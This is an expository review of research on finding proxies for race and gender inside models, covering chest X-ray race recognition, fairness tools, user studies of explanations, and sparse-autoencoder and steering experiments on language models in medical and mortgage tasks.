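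Where a signal appears inside a network depends on the kind of signal. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted shortcuts in chest X-rays and attached a simple classifier to each of several layers. Faint noise across the whole image made the classifiers on the earliest layers extremely overconfident. Signals confined to one spot had little of this effect until the later layers. An auditor who uses Leino and colleagues' method should therefore cut the network in several places, since a single late cut could miss where a diffuse proxy enters.

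### Race in X-rays

Medical images contain a signal of patients' race that experts cannot see, unlike a blurred background, which heat maps show poorly but a person who knows about it can see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images, a task that radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and most of this accuracy carried over to other hospitals. Radiology is the main field for medical AI, accounting for 671 of the 882 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

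The team then searched for the cue by trying to predict race from each suspected cause alone, or by removing it from the image and testing the network again.

| Suspected cue | Test | Score for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build | Predict race from all of them | Up to 0.65 |
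| Bone density | Remove the brightest pixels | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Fine detail | Shrink the picture to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Regions that heat maps highlight | Cover them | At least 0.67 |

The network did about as well after the researchers removed any one of nine squares from the picture, so no single region was necessary. In most cases, one square alone was enough. The network also kept working on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible. Their tables also show a score of only 0.75 after training on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, which fits less well with the other results. The main text does not discuss this score, which could be low simply because balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

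Later work has found partial answers in how staff take the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter that identified technical settings, such as the view, as major contributors to race recognition. The view is the direction the beam passes through the chest, and it often differs between patients who can stand and patients in bed. A hospital's reviewer can understand the view and look it up, unlike a pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Lotter also acted on this cue, reducing the racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate decision threshold for each view, as *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports.

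Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded anatomy and tested whether counts of pixels at each shade of grey carry information about race. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, they do. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in the average brightness of tissues, so the full distribution of greys apparently contains information that averages lose. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex and did poorly at other hospitals. It attributes what success they had to known differences between the patient groups.

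These experiments mostly concern networks that researchers trained to recognise race. In the terms of the 2017 definition, they show that a strong proxy is available in the image. It is a separate question whether a network trained to diagnose disease computes the proxy, and another whether its diagnosis depends on it. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested the first question in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the Gichoya study. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer scored 0.86 for Black patients. The tables of the published version omit this experiment.

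Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test in 2026 and got only 0.64. They used one frontal image per patient and randomly altered the training images, precautions that earlier research had linked to less bias. The difference between the two scores is larger than it looks, because in an evenly split population a yes-or-no proxy that scored 0.86 would have an association of about 0.26 on Datta and colleagues' scale, while one that scored 0.64 would have about 0.03. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced the score at a second hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference at the first.

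A network's activations can also encode race without any training on X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen describe earlier research in which a diagnostic network encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little. An auditor therefore needs to compare a high score on a test for encoded race with the score of an untrained or unrelated network before calling it evidence of a learned proxy.

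Gichoya and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. They measured the models' ability to recognize race and combined the results with other teams' reports of unequal accuracy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* similarly reports that a recent chest X-ray model encoded race more strongly than radiologists could perceive it and had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did. Neither pair of findings establishes that recognizing race causes the gaps.

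Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones differed significantly between racial groups within a hospital. But when the same decision threshold was applied to all patients, 107 models had a significant racial gap in false alarms at one hospital, with a median of 12 per 100 healthy images, and 54 did at the other, with a median of 6. The pattern was the same when the part of the network that processes the image had random, untrained weights. A gap in false alarms therefore does not show that training taught the network to recognise race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. A US lender could not adopt a threshold that differed by race, because that would be an explicit use of race.

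Some researchers are trying to make the cue visible to people. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that alters chest X-rays so that researchers can see how a diagnostic network responds. It proposes this partly because experts must inspect many heat maps, and the maps can stay nearly the same when the network's weights are randomized. In principle, an expert could compare an original X-ray with an altered version that the network classifies as another race, and describe the differences. But the software might alter several things at once, including some that don't affect the diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) builds on an approach that compares two heat maps, one for the disease and one for the demographic attribute. In the team's earlier work on brain scans, overlap between such maps suggested that Alzheimer's classifiers used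 sex and race. Such a comparison can link a diagnosis to a protected attribute even if nobody can say what the shared pixels depict.

### A racial gap with almost no credit to race

The same mismatch between explanations and outcomes occurs in tabular data, where every input has a name. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a tool that checks a dataset for bias by training a small neural network on it and analysing that network. On US census data, with race, sex, age and native country among the inputs, the average Shapley value was 0.010 for race, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. By these values, race hardly mattered, but the network predicted high income for one racial group only 56 percent as often as for the other, far below the 80 percent that US employment regulators use as a warning sign.

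Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions through correlated features. This is plausible, because the Shapley value of race measures only what the race column adds and attributes the effect of any proxy to the proxy itself. But incomes in the census differ by race, so even an accurate model would show a gap, and the tool does not identify which feature or combination of features accounts for it. The figure of 56 percent is also rough, because the tool splits each attribute into two groups at a single cut-off. Its developers concede that this does not suit attributes with more than two categories, and race has five in this dataset.

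A low attribution score for a protected attribute is weak evidence that a model ignores it, because builders can make a model's explanations hide a feature that it uses, as *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. Even accurate explanations of the network that FairLint-DL trains may not apply to the one a company deploys. Rawal and colleagues trained two models to imitate Amazon's product rankings. Both were 69 percent accurate, but their most important features, as measured by Shapley values, differed.

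FairLint-DL also tries to produce something like a witness. It forces individual neurons on or off and records how far its main bias score changes. On the census data, it rated the second layer the most sensitive to bias, and within that layer neurons 30, 17 and 8 had the largest effect on the score. But the score is a doubtful measure of bias. For each person, the tool averages the network's predictions over all values of the protected attributes and calculates the entropy of that average. A network that gave everyone a 50 percent chance regardless of race, sex or age would get 1 bit, the maximum. Something similar seems to have happened with a German credit dataset, where the average score was 0.935 bits and the tool counted every applicant as a victim of discrimination. Yet changing an applicant's age and sex barely moved the prediction: on average, an applicant's lowest prediction was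 94 percent of the highest. Neurons that change this score may control how confident the network is rather than how it treats any group. A developer could switch off neuron 30 to test its effect, but the tool identifies the neuron only by number, which would not help a reviewer decide whether its use was acceptable.

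## Experiments with lay readers

A reviewer can't judge a neuron by its number, but might be able to judge a chart of named features. Several research teams have tested whether people who see such explanations notice bias and decide more fairly. Most of their participants were crowdworkers, who complete short paid tasks online. In most of these experiments, people could see race or gender on the screen, which makes bias easier to spot. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared bias of this kind with bias that came through a proxy.

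### A loan model with a known proxy

The team started with about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper, each either repaid on time or late. The records did not include gender, so the researchers invented one for each borrower, such that 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men had repaid on time. They also gave each borrower a college, either mixed or women's. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so that prestige would not interfere.

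The researchers then trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features and turn the sum into a probability. Some participants worked with a model that used gender (direct bias), and others with one that used college instead and had learned to penalise women's colleges (proxy bias).

The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States and kept 350 after attention checks. Each person judged ten loan applicants, received some information about the model, then judged ten more. For each applicant, the screen showed the model's prediction, five ordinary features such as loan size and occupation, and either gender or college. In every set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Participants marked on a five-point scale whether they expected the applicant to repay on time.

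About 60 percent of participants also saw an explanation, a chart with one bar per feature. Blue bars showed features that counted towards repayment on time, and red bars showed those that counted towards late repayment. The bar lengths came from the model's weights.

This is a favourable case for explanations because the bars were exact, there were only six of them (the chart left out nine other features that the model used), and college was the only strong proxy in the data. But the chart could not show the link between college and gender, and a reader cannot tell from the name "Bryn Mawr College" that it is a women's college.

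Between the first and second sets of applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model had approved 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, which fails the 80 percent test from US employment law. About half of the participants in the college version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half read only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as zip code for race.

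The study measured three things:

- how far participants agreed, from 1 to 5, that the model was fair across genders
- whether they gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model
- gender parity, which is the share of women a participant approved divided by the share of men. The model's own parity was 0.67.

### Noticing bias and correcting it

The table gives the changes in each measure. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

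| What the researchers added | Bias through | Fairness rating | Share citing unfairness | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gender | −0.89* | +33 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanation | College | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosure, no explanation | Gender | −0.29 | +10 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, no explanation | College | −0.21 | +4 points | +0.04 |
| Bias and college disclosures, no explanation | College | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 |
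| Bias disclosure, with explanation | Gender | −0.01 | +7 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanation | College | −0.43* | +3 points | +0.10* |
| Bias and college disclosures, with explanation | College | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* |

When the model used gender, the explanation made the bias obvious, and participants rated the model as much less fair. But they still followed the bias. Their approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower than that of participants without an explanation, while the approval rate for men barely changed.

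When the model used college, the explanation did not help people notice the bias. It still made their decisions less fair, lowering approvals of women by 7 points and leaving approvals of men unchanged. Participants who saw the chart also rated the model 0.69 points more predictable on a five-point scale. They apparently felt that they could follow its reasoning, and they could, except for the bias in it.

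Their written comments suggest what went wrong. Participants without the chart sometimes judged colleges by their own ideas of prestige, while those with the chart tended to read the model's penalty as a fact about the college. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another wrote of a mixed college that "the university is listed as a good one".

People who were told about both the bias and the colleges, but were given no explanations, rated the model as less fair. The gender parity of their decisions did not rise significantly, but a moderate improvement is still possible because the group had only 48 people and the estimate of +0.06 has a standard error of 0.05.

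When participants saw explanations, the disclosures improved both their opinions and their decisions in the college case. Parity rose by 0.16 when participants learned which colleges were associated with women, and by 0.10 when they received only the general warning about proxies. In the gender case, the disclosure raised approvals of women by 8 points, but the change in parity was not significant.

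These gains are measured from the low level that the explanation itself had produced. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had an explanation and both disclosures with people who had no explanation or disclosures. The informed group was much more likely to recognise the bias, but the parity of its decisions was only 0.03 higher, which could easily be chance. The disclosures therefore did little more for decisions than offset the harm from the explanation.

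The design leaves some doubt about how much the disclosures helped. Nobody judged the second set of applicants without a disclosure, and the survey between the sets asked everyone whether the model was fair across genders, which alone might have made some people more careful. Every participant also worked with a biased model, so a lower rating after the disclosure could mean that people understood the proxy or that they simply believed the researchers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a group whose model used college in a harmless way.

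Gender parity also lowered expected accuracy in this study. Women repaid late more often in the constructed data, so following the biased model raised expected accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. A participant who cared only about correct predictions had a reason to follow it.

### Bidding for rooms and judging defendants

Wang, Liang and Yin reported a similar effect for race in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023). Their participants acted as travel agents bidding for one-night rentals in New York. A bid succeeded if it reached the host's hidden asking price, and lower successful bids earned more. Participants saw 21 features of each listing, including the host's race. Four of the five groups also saw a price prediction from either a strongly biased model or one trained to be nearly neutral. Half of the participants in these four groups saw each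 feature coloured by its Shapley value, so the colours for the biased model showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price.

The researchers measured bids as a share of the client's budget and subtracted each participant's average bid to white hosts from their average bid to Black hosts. The median gap was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them, or about $2 and $5 less for Black hosts on a $200 budget. For two nearly identical listings whose hosts differed in race, the median gap was zero without explanations and about $7 with them. The model's bias mattered more than the explanation did. Across all listings, the gap was under $1 with the nearly neutral model and about $16 with the biased one. When participants later bid without any model, the differences between the groups disappeared.

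Wang and colleagues kept 459 of 678 participants, excluding the rest mostly for inattention, and warn that the stakes were low. The payment scheme also complicates the result. Black hosts in the data asked for less on average, $135 against $162 for comparable listings, so participants could earn more by using an explanation that highlighted race to predict prices. A participant could notice the bias and disapprove of it but still have a financial reason to bid lower.

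The style of the explanation may also matter. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 crowdworkers predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, made by a logistic regression that used race. Each worker saw one of four explanation styles: the weight of each feature, reoffending statistics for people with each characteristic, similar past cases, or changes that would have altered the prediction. The workers rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Half of the workers saw predictions from a model retrained on data processed to reduce racial bias.

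On average, workers gave lower ratings to the predictions that depended on race and higher ratings to the retrained model. This is better evidence of recognition than a drop in ratings after a disclosure, because the workers had to tell the cases apart themselves. Workers distinguished the two kinds of prediction more clearly when they saw explanations of the individual case, by similar cases or counterfactuals, than when they saw explanations of the whole model.

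A counterfactual that named race had the strongest effect, but only on workers who thought that using race was unfair. A third of the workers considered it fair or had no objection, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the retrained one. The finding that counterfactuals had the strongest effect is tentative, because it became significant only after Dodge and colleagues added the workers' attitudes to the analysis, and each combination of model and explanation style had only about 20 people.

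### The same advice with different words highlighted

The previous experiments compared people who saw an explanation with people who didn't, or one explanation format with another. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) kept the format and the advice the same and changed only which words the explanation highlighted.

Researchers asked 600 lay people to decide whether each of 14 short online biographies described a professor or a teacher. One group saw highlights from a model trained on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights from a model trained on words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also less obvious proxies such as "dance" and "engineering". A third group saw the recommendations without highlights. The researchers chose biographies on which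 both models gave the same recommendation.

The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people, always in line with stereotypes. They labelled three of the four women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors, but labelled all three men professors correctly.

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted considered the model less fair and overrode it more often, especially when it followed a stereotype, and the gap in errors between women and men narrowed. Participants who saw job-related words highlighted followed the stereotypes more than people who saw no explanation, and the gap widened. Neither explanation made decisions more accurate or helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

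Fairness can improve without any such insight. Half of the 12 recommendations that matched a stereotype were correct, so a person who reversed one in five of them at random would, on average, get as many answers right as a person who followed them all. But the expected gap between the error rates for women and men professors would fall from 75 percentage points to 40, because the reversals would correct some errors about women and introduce others about men. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped anyone recognise bias.

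The job-related explanation is more worrying for anyone looking for proxies. Its highlighted words looked reasonable, but they were faithful to a model whose errors followed gender stereotypes. A reader who checks only whether each word is relevant to the job would accept that model and reject the other, although both made the same mistakes on these biographies.

### Why explanations can increase acceptance

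One possible reason is that people take any explanation as a sign of quality. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that several studies found an explanation can raise trust in a model's advice just by being there, sometimes regardless of its quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a similar shortcut, in which people treat explanations as a general sign of competence and stop checking individual recommendations.

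The content of an explanation must matter as well as general trust, because in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues two explanations of identical advice pushed people in opposite directions. In the loan study, some participants simply weighed the red bars against the blue ones. One was told that the model was biased but still agreed with its prediction that a woman would pay late, because she seemed to have "more negatives than positives". This participant counted the model's penalty for being a woman as evidence about her.

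People can more easily resist a model's penalty on a feature if they have their own view of that feature. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) recorded people thinking aloud as they worked with a model, and describes how they used their own beliefs to decide when to override it. Almost everyone has an opinion about using gender in lending, but few people have one about the repayment habits of Bryn Mawr graduates, so they have little to weigh against the model's penalty. This could explain why the loan chart exposed direct bias and not proxy bias, though it does not explain why decisions became less fair in both cases.

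Some participants deferred to the AI. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In the college version of the loan study, people who trusted AI more at the start rated the biased model as fairer.

An experiment could distinguish these accounts by leaving the college bar out of some loan applicants' charts, but none of these studies included one. If participants who saw those charts still approved fewer women than participants who saw no chart, the cause would be the presence of an explanation; otherwise, it would be the bar itself.

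### Stating the association outright

An ordinary feature chart supplies only half of a witness because it shows influence but not association. In the loan study, the bars showed each college's influence, and the disclosure about colleges gave its association with gender. Readers who received both had something close to a complete witness, while those who received the bars and a general warning about proxies had only the influence.

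Comparing these two groups gives a rough idea of what the association adds. The share of people who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing rose by 22 percentage points in the group that learned about the colleges and by 3 in the group that did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The corresponding gains in parity, 0.16 and 0.10, are too close to tell apart given their standard errors. Telling people about the association gave them a reason to object, but it is uncertain how much it changed their decisions.

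Correcting bias one applicant at a time is hard even for someone who understands the proxy. Participants saw each applicant separately and could not compare the whole group before deciding which women to approve. Some forgot which colleges were women's colleges. One participant, who had received only the general warning, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory.

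A compliance reviewer makes one decision about the whole model, and developers can then remove the proxy for every applicant. Recognition matters more for this job than correcting individual predictions, and the combination of explanation and association did best on recognition. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues is consistent with this, since only people with both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty network. However, nobody in the loan study had to approve or reject a model, so that study supports this use of witnesses only indirectly.

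Even if everyone recognized proxy use perfectly, they would still disagree about what to do. Some workers in the 2019 study accepted the use of race, though they had read the same sentences as everyone else. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* that people may also accept unequal results if they think the inequality reflects a real difference. They asked 85 people to rate cancer-detection models for two unnamed racial groups. When models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, participants preferred a joint model that was equally accurate for both. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to see a joint model that kept the difference as fairer.

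A reader of a witness could likewise reason that the penalty is fair because graduates of women's colleges in the data repaid late more often. A reviewer could answer this only by knowing why they repaid late, which a measure of association does not show. Tong and colleagues' abstract and introduction conflict on how the amount of training data affected these judgements. The abstract reports that people were more willing to accept gaps that matched an imbalance in the data, but the introduction reports that they were less willing to accept gaps they attributed to such an imbalance.

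### A hopeful result from 2026

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that shows the size and direction of a model's overall ethnic bias and how much each feature contributes to it. Forty-eight people, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories the researchers had made independent of race and sex. Each participant made decisions without AI advice, with AI advice, and with both the advice and the chart. The advice was right exactly half the time, and the charts came from random numbers rather than a real model.

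For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, ignoring which group was denied more often. The average gap was 27 percentage points for people working alone, 19 with advice and 14 with the chart. The researchers concluded that the explanations made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that participants made only 8 decisions alone, but 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the coin-toss figures are so close to the results that the experiment gives little reason to think the chart reduced bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. An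 inexpensive repeat with equal numbers of decisions would settle whether the chart reduces bias.

### Who took part

None of these experiments on fairness recruited compliance staff, loan officers or people whom a model had turned down. Tong and colleagues came closest to a technical audience, recruiting through a computing department, graduate dormitories and online data-science groups. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 70 health workers used explanations to improve a model's training data. Those who saw both feature importance and descriptions of the data improved the model's accuracy most, but this result does not establish whether professionals would spot a proxy.

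Crowdworkers differ from institutional reviewers in ways that could skew the results in either direction. A compliance officer knows fair lending law, can ask for more data and may have weeks to decide, but may also have a commercial reason to find a proxy acceptable. The rental participants spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole experiment, and no participant's choices affected a real host or borrower. Crowdworkers are more like applicants, who also lack training and receive little explanation. But the participants judged a series of strangers rather than seeing one decision about their own life.

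### AI models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the participants. They adapted five earlier studies of explanations and gave the tasks to 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. For each study, they ranked the conditions by the models' responses and calculated the correlation between this ranking and the human one, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

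The average correlation was 0.65. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B lowest, at 0.31. These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or more half of the time. The method is also designed to match the order of the conditions, not the size of the differences between them, so it could suggest which of two explanations people would find more useful but could not have supplied the effect sizes in the loan study.

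None of the five studies tested whether participants recognised bias, and AI models seem poorly suited to testing this. On a task that used biographies from the same collection as the professor and teacher experiment, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. A study of proxies would have a similar problem, because a language model has probably read many times that Bryn Mawr is a women's college and cannot easily stand in for a reader who has never heard of it.

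## Experiments on the internals of language models

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for a proxy inside a language model. These express the model's activations in terms of units called latents, which people can often name. Researchers found a latent for race in one set of experiments but not in another. The edit that reduced bias most reliably did not require a human-interpretable witness.

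### From activations to latents

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each layer holds 2,304 activations for every token. Like the units in the X-ray example, each of them can mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that converts the activations, a, into a much longer list of coefficients, c, with one coefficient for each latent. It then rebuilds the activations from the coefficients:

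c = h(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂c + b₂

The function h sets most coefficients to zero. Each column of W₂ is a fixed pattern of activations that belongs to one latent, so the second line adds up a few patterns in different strengths. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖c‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many latents at once. Neither term refers to meaning, but researchers hope that a latent that is rarely active will be active for a single reason. Human evaluators have found latents far easier to interpret than raw activations, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

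A search for a witness then has four steps:

1. Run texts about people whose protected attribute is known through the model, and record the latents.
2. Find the latents whose values predict the attribute.
3. Label each of these latents from the passages that activate it most. Usually another language model writes the label.
4. Steer the latent by adding to its value, or ablate it by setting its value to zero, and check whether the output changes.

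Step 2 tests association and step 4 tests influence, but neither matches the 2017 definitions exactly. Step 2 tests only whether a latent predicts race, not whether race predicts the latent. A latent with a different value for each neighbourhood could predict race well even though race would not predict its value, as with the locker number in Tschantz's gym.

The 2017 measure of influence replaces a value with one from another real person. Steering adds an amount the researcher chooses, which can produce activations that no real text would cause. Ablation sets a latent to zero, so it is less likely to cause this problem when the latent is usually off. An auditor could match the 2017 measure more closely by inserting the latent's value from another person's file, but none of the experiments below did this for single latents.

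The search is also incomplete because it covers only the latents that one autoencoder happened to learn. Gadgil and colleagues used autoencoders that reproduced about 90 percent of the variation in the activations, so the search would miss a proxy in the remaining 10 percent.

### A latent for race in medical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied these steps to two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries for adults who identified as Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mention race. They recorded the highest value that each of about 16,000 latents reached in each summary, then trained a classifier to predict race from these values.

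The best predictor in each model was a latent that responded to mentions of African-American ethnicity. On its own, it scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (0.5 is chance). Ahsan and Wallace call this a strong correlation, but in an evenly split population, yes-or-no proxies with these scores would have associations of only about 0.03 and 0.08.

The passages that activated the latent reveal more than the scores. It fired on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also fired on cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. That latent fired on a note that a patient's son was in prison.

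The paper gives no separate score for summaries that never mention race, so it is uncertain how much of the prediction comes from these other words. If a tenth of the patients were Black and every explicit mention of race concerned one of them, a latent that fired only on those mentions would already score about 0.7.

### Labels that mislead

Neuronpedia, a public website, provides labels, based on general text, for the latents in these models. It labels one latent "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In the hospital notes, that latent fired on heart-valve replacements and tube changes. The general examples also involved replacing parts, but the label described the vehicles rather than the replacement. Another latent, labelled as highway development, fired on the word "bypass" and concerned blood flow. A reviewer who saw the original labels would probably have dismissed both latents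 as irrelevant to a medical decision.

Ahsan and Wallace had a larger language model write a new label for each latent from ten hospital passages that activated it and ten that did not. The new labels suited the medical setting better but were still incomplete. For example, the race latent in the smaller model became "Term 'African-American' ethnicity". This label describes an unremarkable response to notes that state a patient's race and omits the latent's link to cocaine and prison. A reviewer needs to see the passages as well as the label to judge the latent.

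### Steering a patient's race

To test the race latent's influence, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Each model had to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no and explain its reasoning. The researchers increased the race latent by 3 percent of the strongest latent's value in the smaller model and 6 percent in the larger one.

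After steering, the smaller model described every patient as Black, and the larger one described 78 percent of them that way. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

Ahsan and Wallace searched the written reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found no mention of race, though this search could miss indirect references. In one example, the unsteered model reported that the note did not mention race and gave no sign of risk. After steering, it described the patient as African American, answered yes, and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A clinician would see the patient's race on the first line but nothing to indicate that it had affected the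 answer.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers used 100 other accounts to choose the steering strength, based on a ratio that rose with the share of "yes" answers and fell as the text became less fluent. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect, because the researchers had to use latents for "white" from later layers than the race latent. In the middle layers, where the race latent was, the latents for "white" also fired on phrases like "white blood cell".

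A more basic problem is that the latent covers gunshot wounds and arrests as well as race. Raising it may therefore suggest to the model both that the patient is Black and that the patient has a violent history. Writing "African-American" into the accounts and asking the same question would help separate these effects. The paper reports that test only for other questions, where race mattered much less.

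### Simple stories and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether ablating the latent would reduce bias. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared ablation with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
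| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The researchers then tried more realistic tasks. They took pairs of notes about real patients that differed only in the stated race and asked whether each note showed a risk of the same conditions. They also asked whether to offer pain medication in 100 written cases that all called for it.

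Race affected the answers in all five tests. On average, stating that the patient was Black multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.2 for cocaine abuse and high blood pressure, and by 1.7 for fibroids. The smaller model was more likely to give Black patients pain medication, and the larger one was less likely to. Even the largest of these effects could change the probability of a "yes" by at most 13 percentage points, far less than the steering did.

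The researchers chose seven race-related latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, and set them to zero. The racial gap stayed the same in three tests and shrank in the other two, by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for high blood pressure. Ablating race latents in five layers instead of one did not help. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

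In these tests, the note stated the patient's race, and the researchers removed the latents that respond to words for race. The gap remained, so the information must have reached the output some other way. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks it may be entangled with clinical concepts. A reviewer would then have to determine whether each clinical latent was a proxy for race, which the search for a witness was meant to reveal.

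### Mortgage decisions with no race latent

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no race latent. Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, created 1,500 pairs of imaginary mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. Gemma 3 12B, a newer Google model, approved 27.27 percent of the applicants with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

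The researchers then looked for hidden bias without using an autoencoder. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the white name from those for the Black name and averaged the result over all pairs. They added multiples of this average difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains racial information that can affect decisions but normally suppresses it.

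The experiment shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it does so for real applicants. The smallest multiple the researchers tried was 5, whereas a multiple of 1 would match the average difference between real names and so be closest to the swap in the 2017 measure. Swapping the names in the original pairs changed about 1.5 percent of decisions, with no clear preference for either group, which suggests that a multiple of 1 would also have little effect. The average difference is about 1 percent of the size of the activations, so a multiple of 40 is a very large change.

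As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the difference between pairs of names from the same racial group. Steering with it reversed far fewer decisions. But the placebo difference was also much smaller than the racial difference, so if they used the same multiples of both, the placebo steering was weaker. A better placebo would be the same size as the racial difference.

They also report that the bias runs in one direction, because steering applicants with Black names towards the white average rarely turned denials into approvals. But the model denied most applicants even without steering, and steering that only disrupts the model might lead to denials whatever its direction. The right comparison is with approved applicants who had Black names, and the paper's text appears to mislabel that result. In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B,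 it often stopped the model from giving a valid answer.

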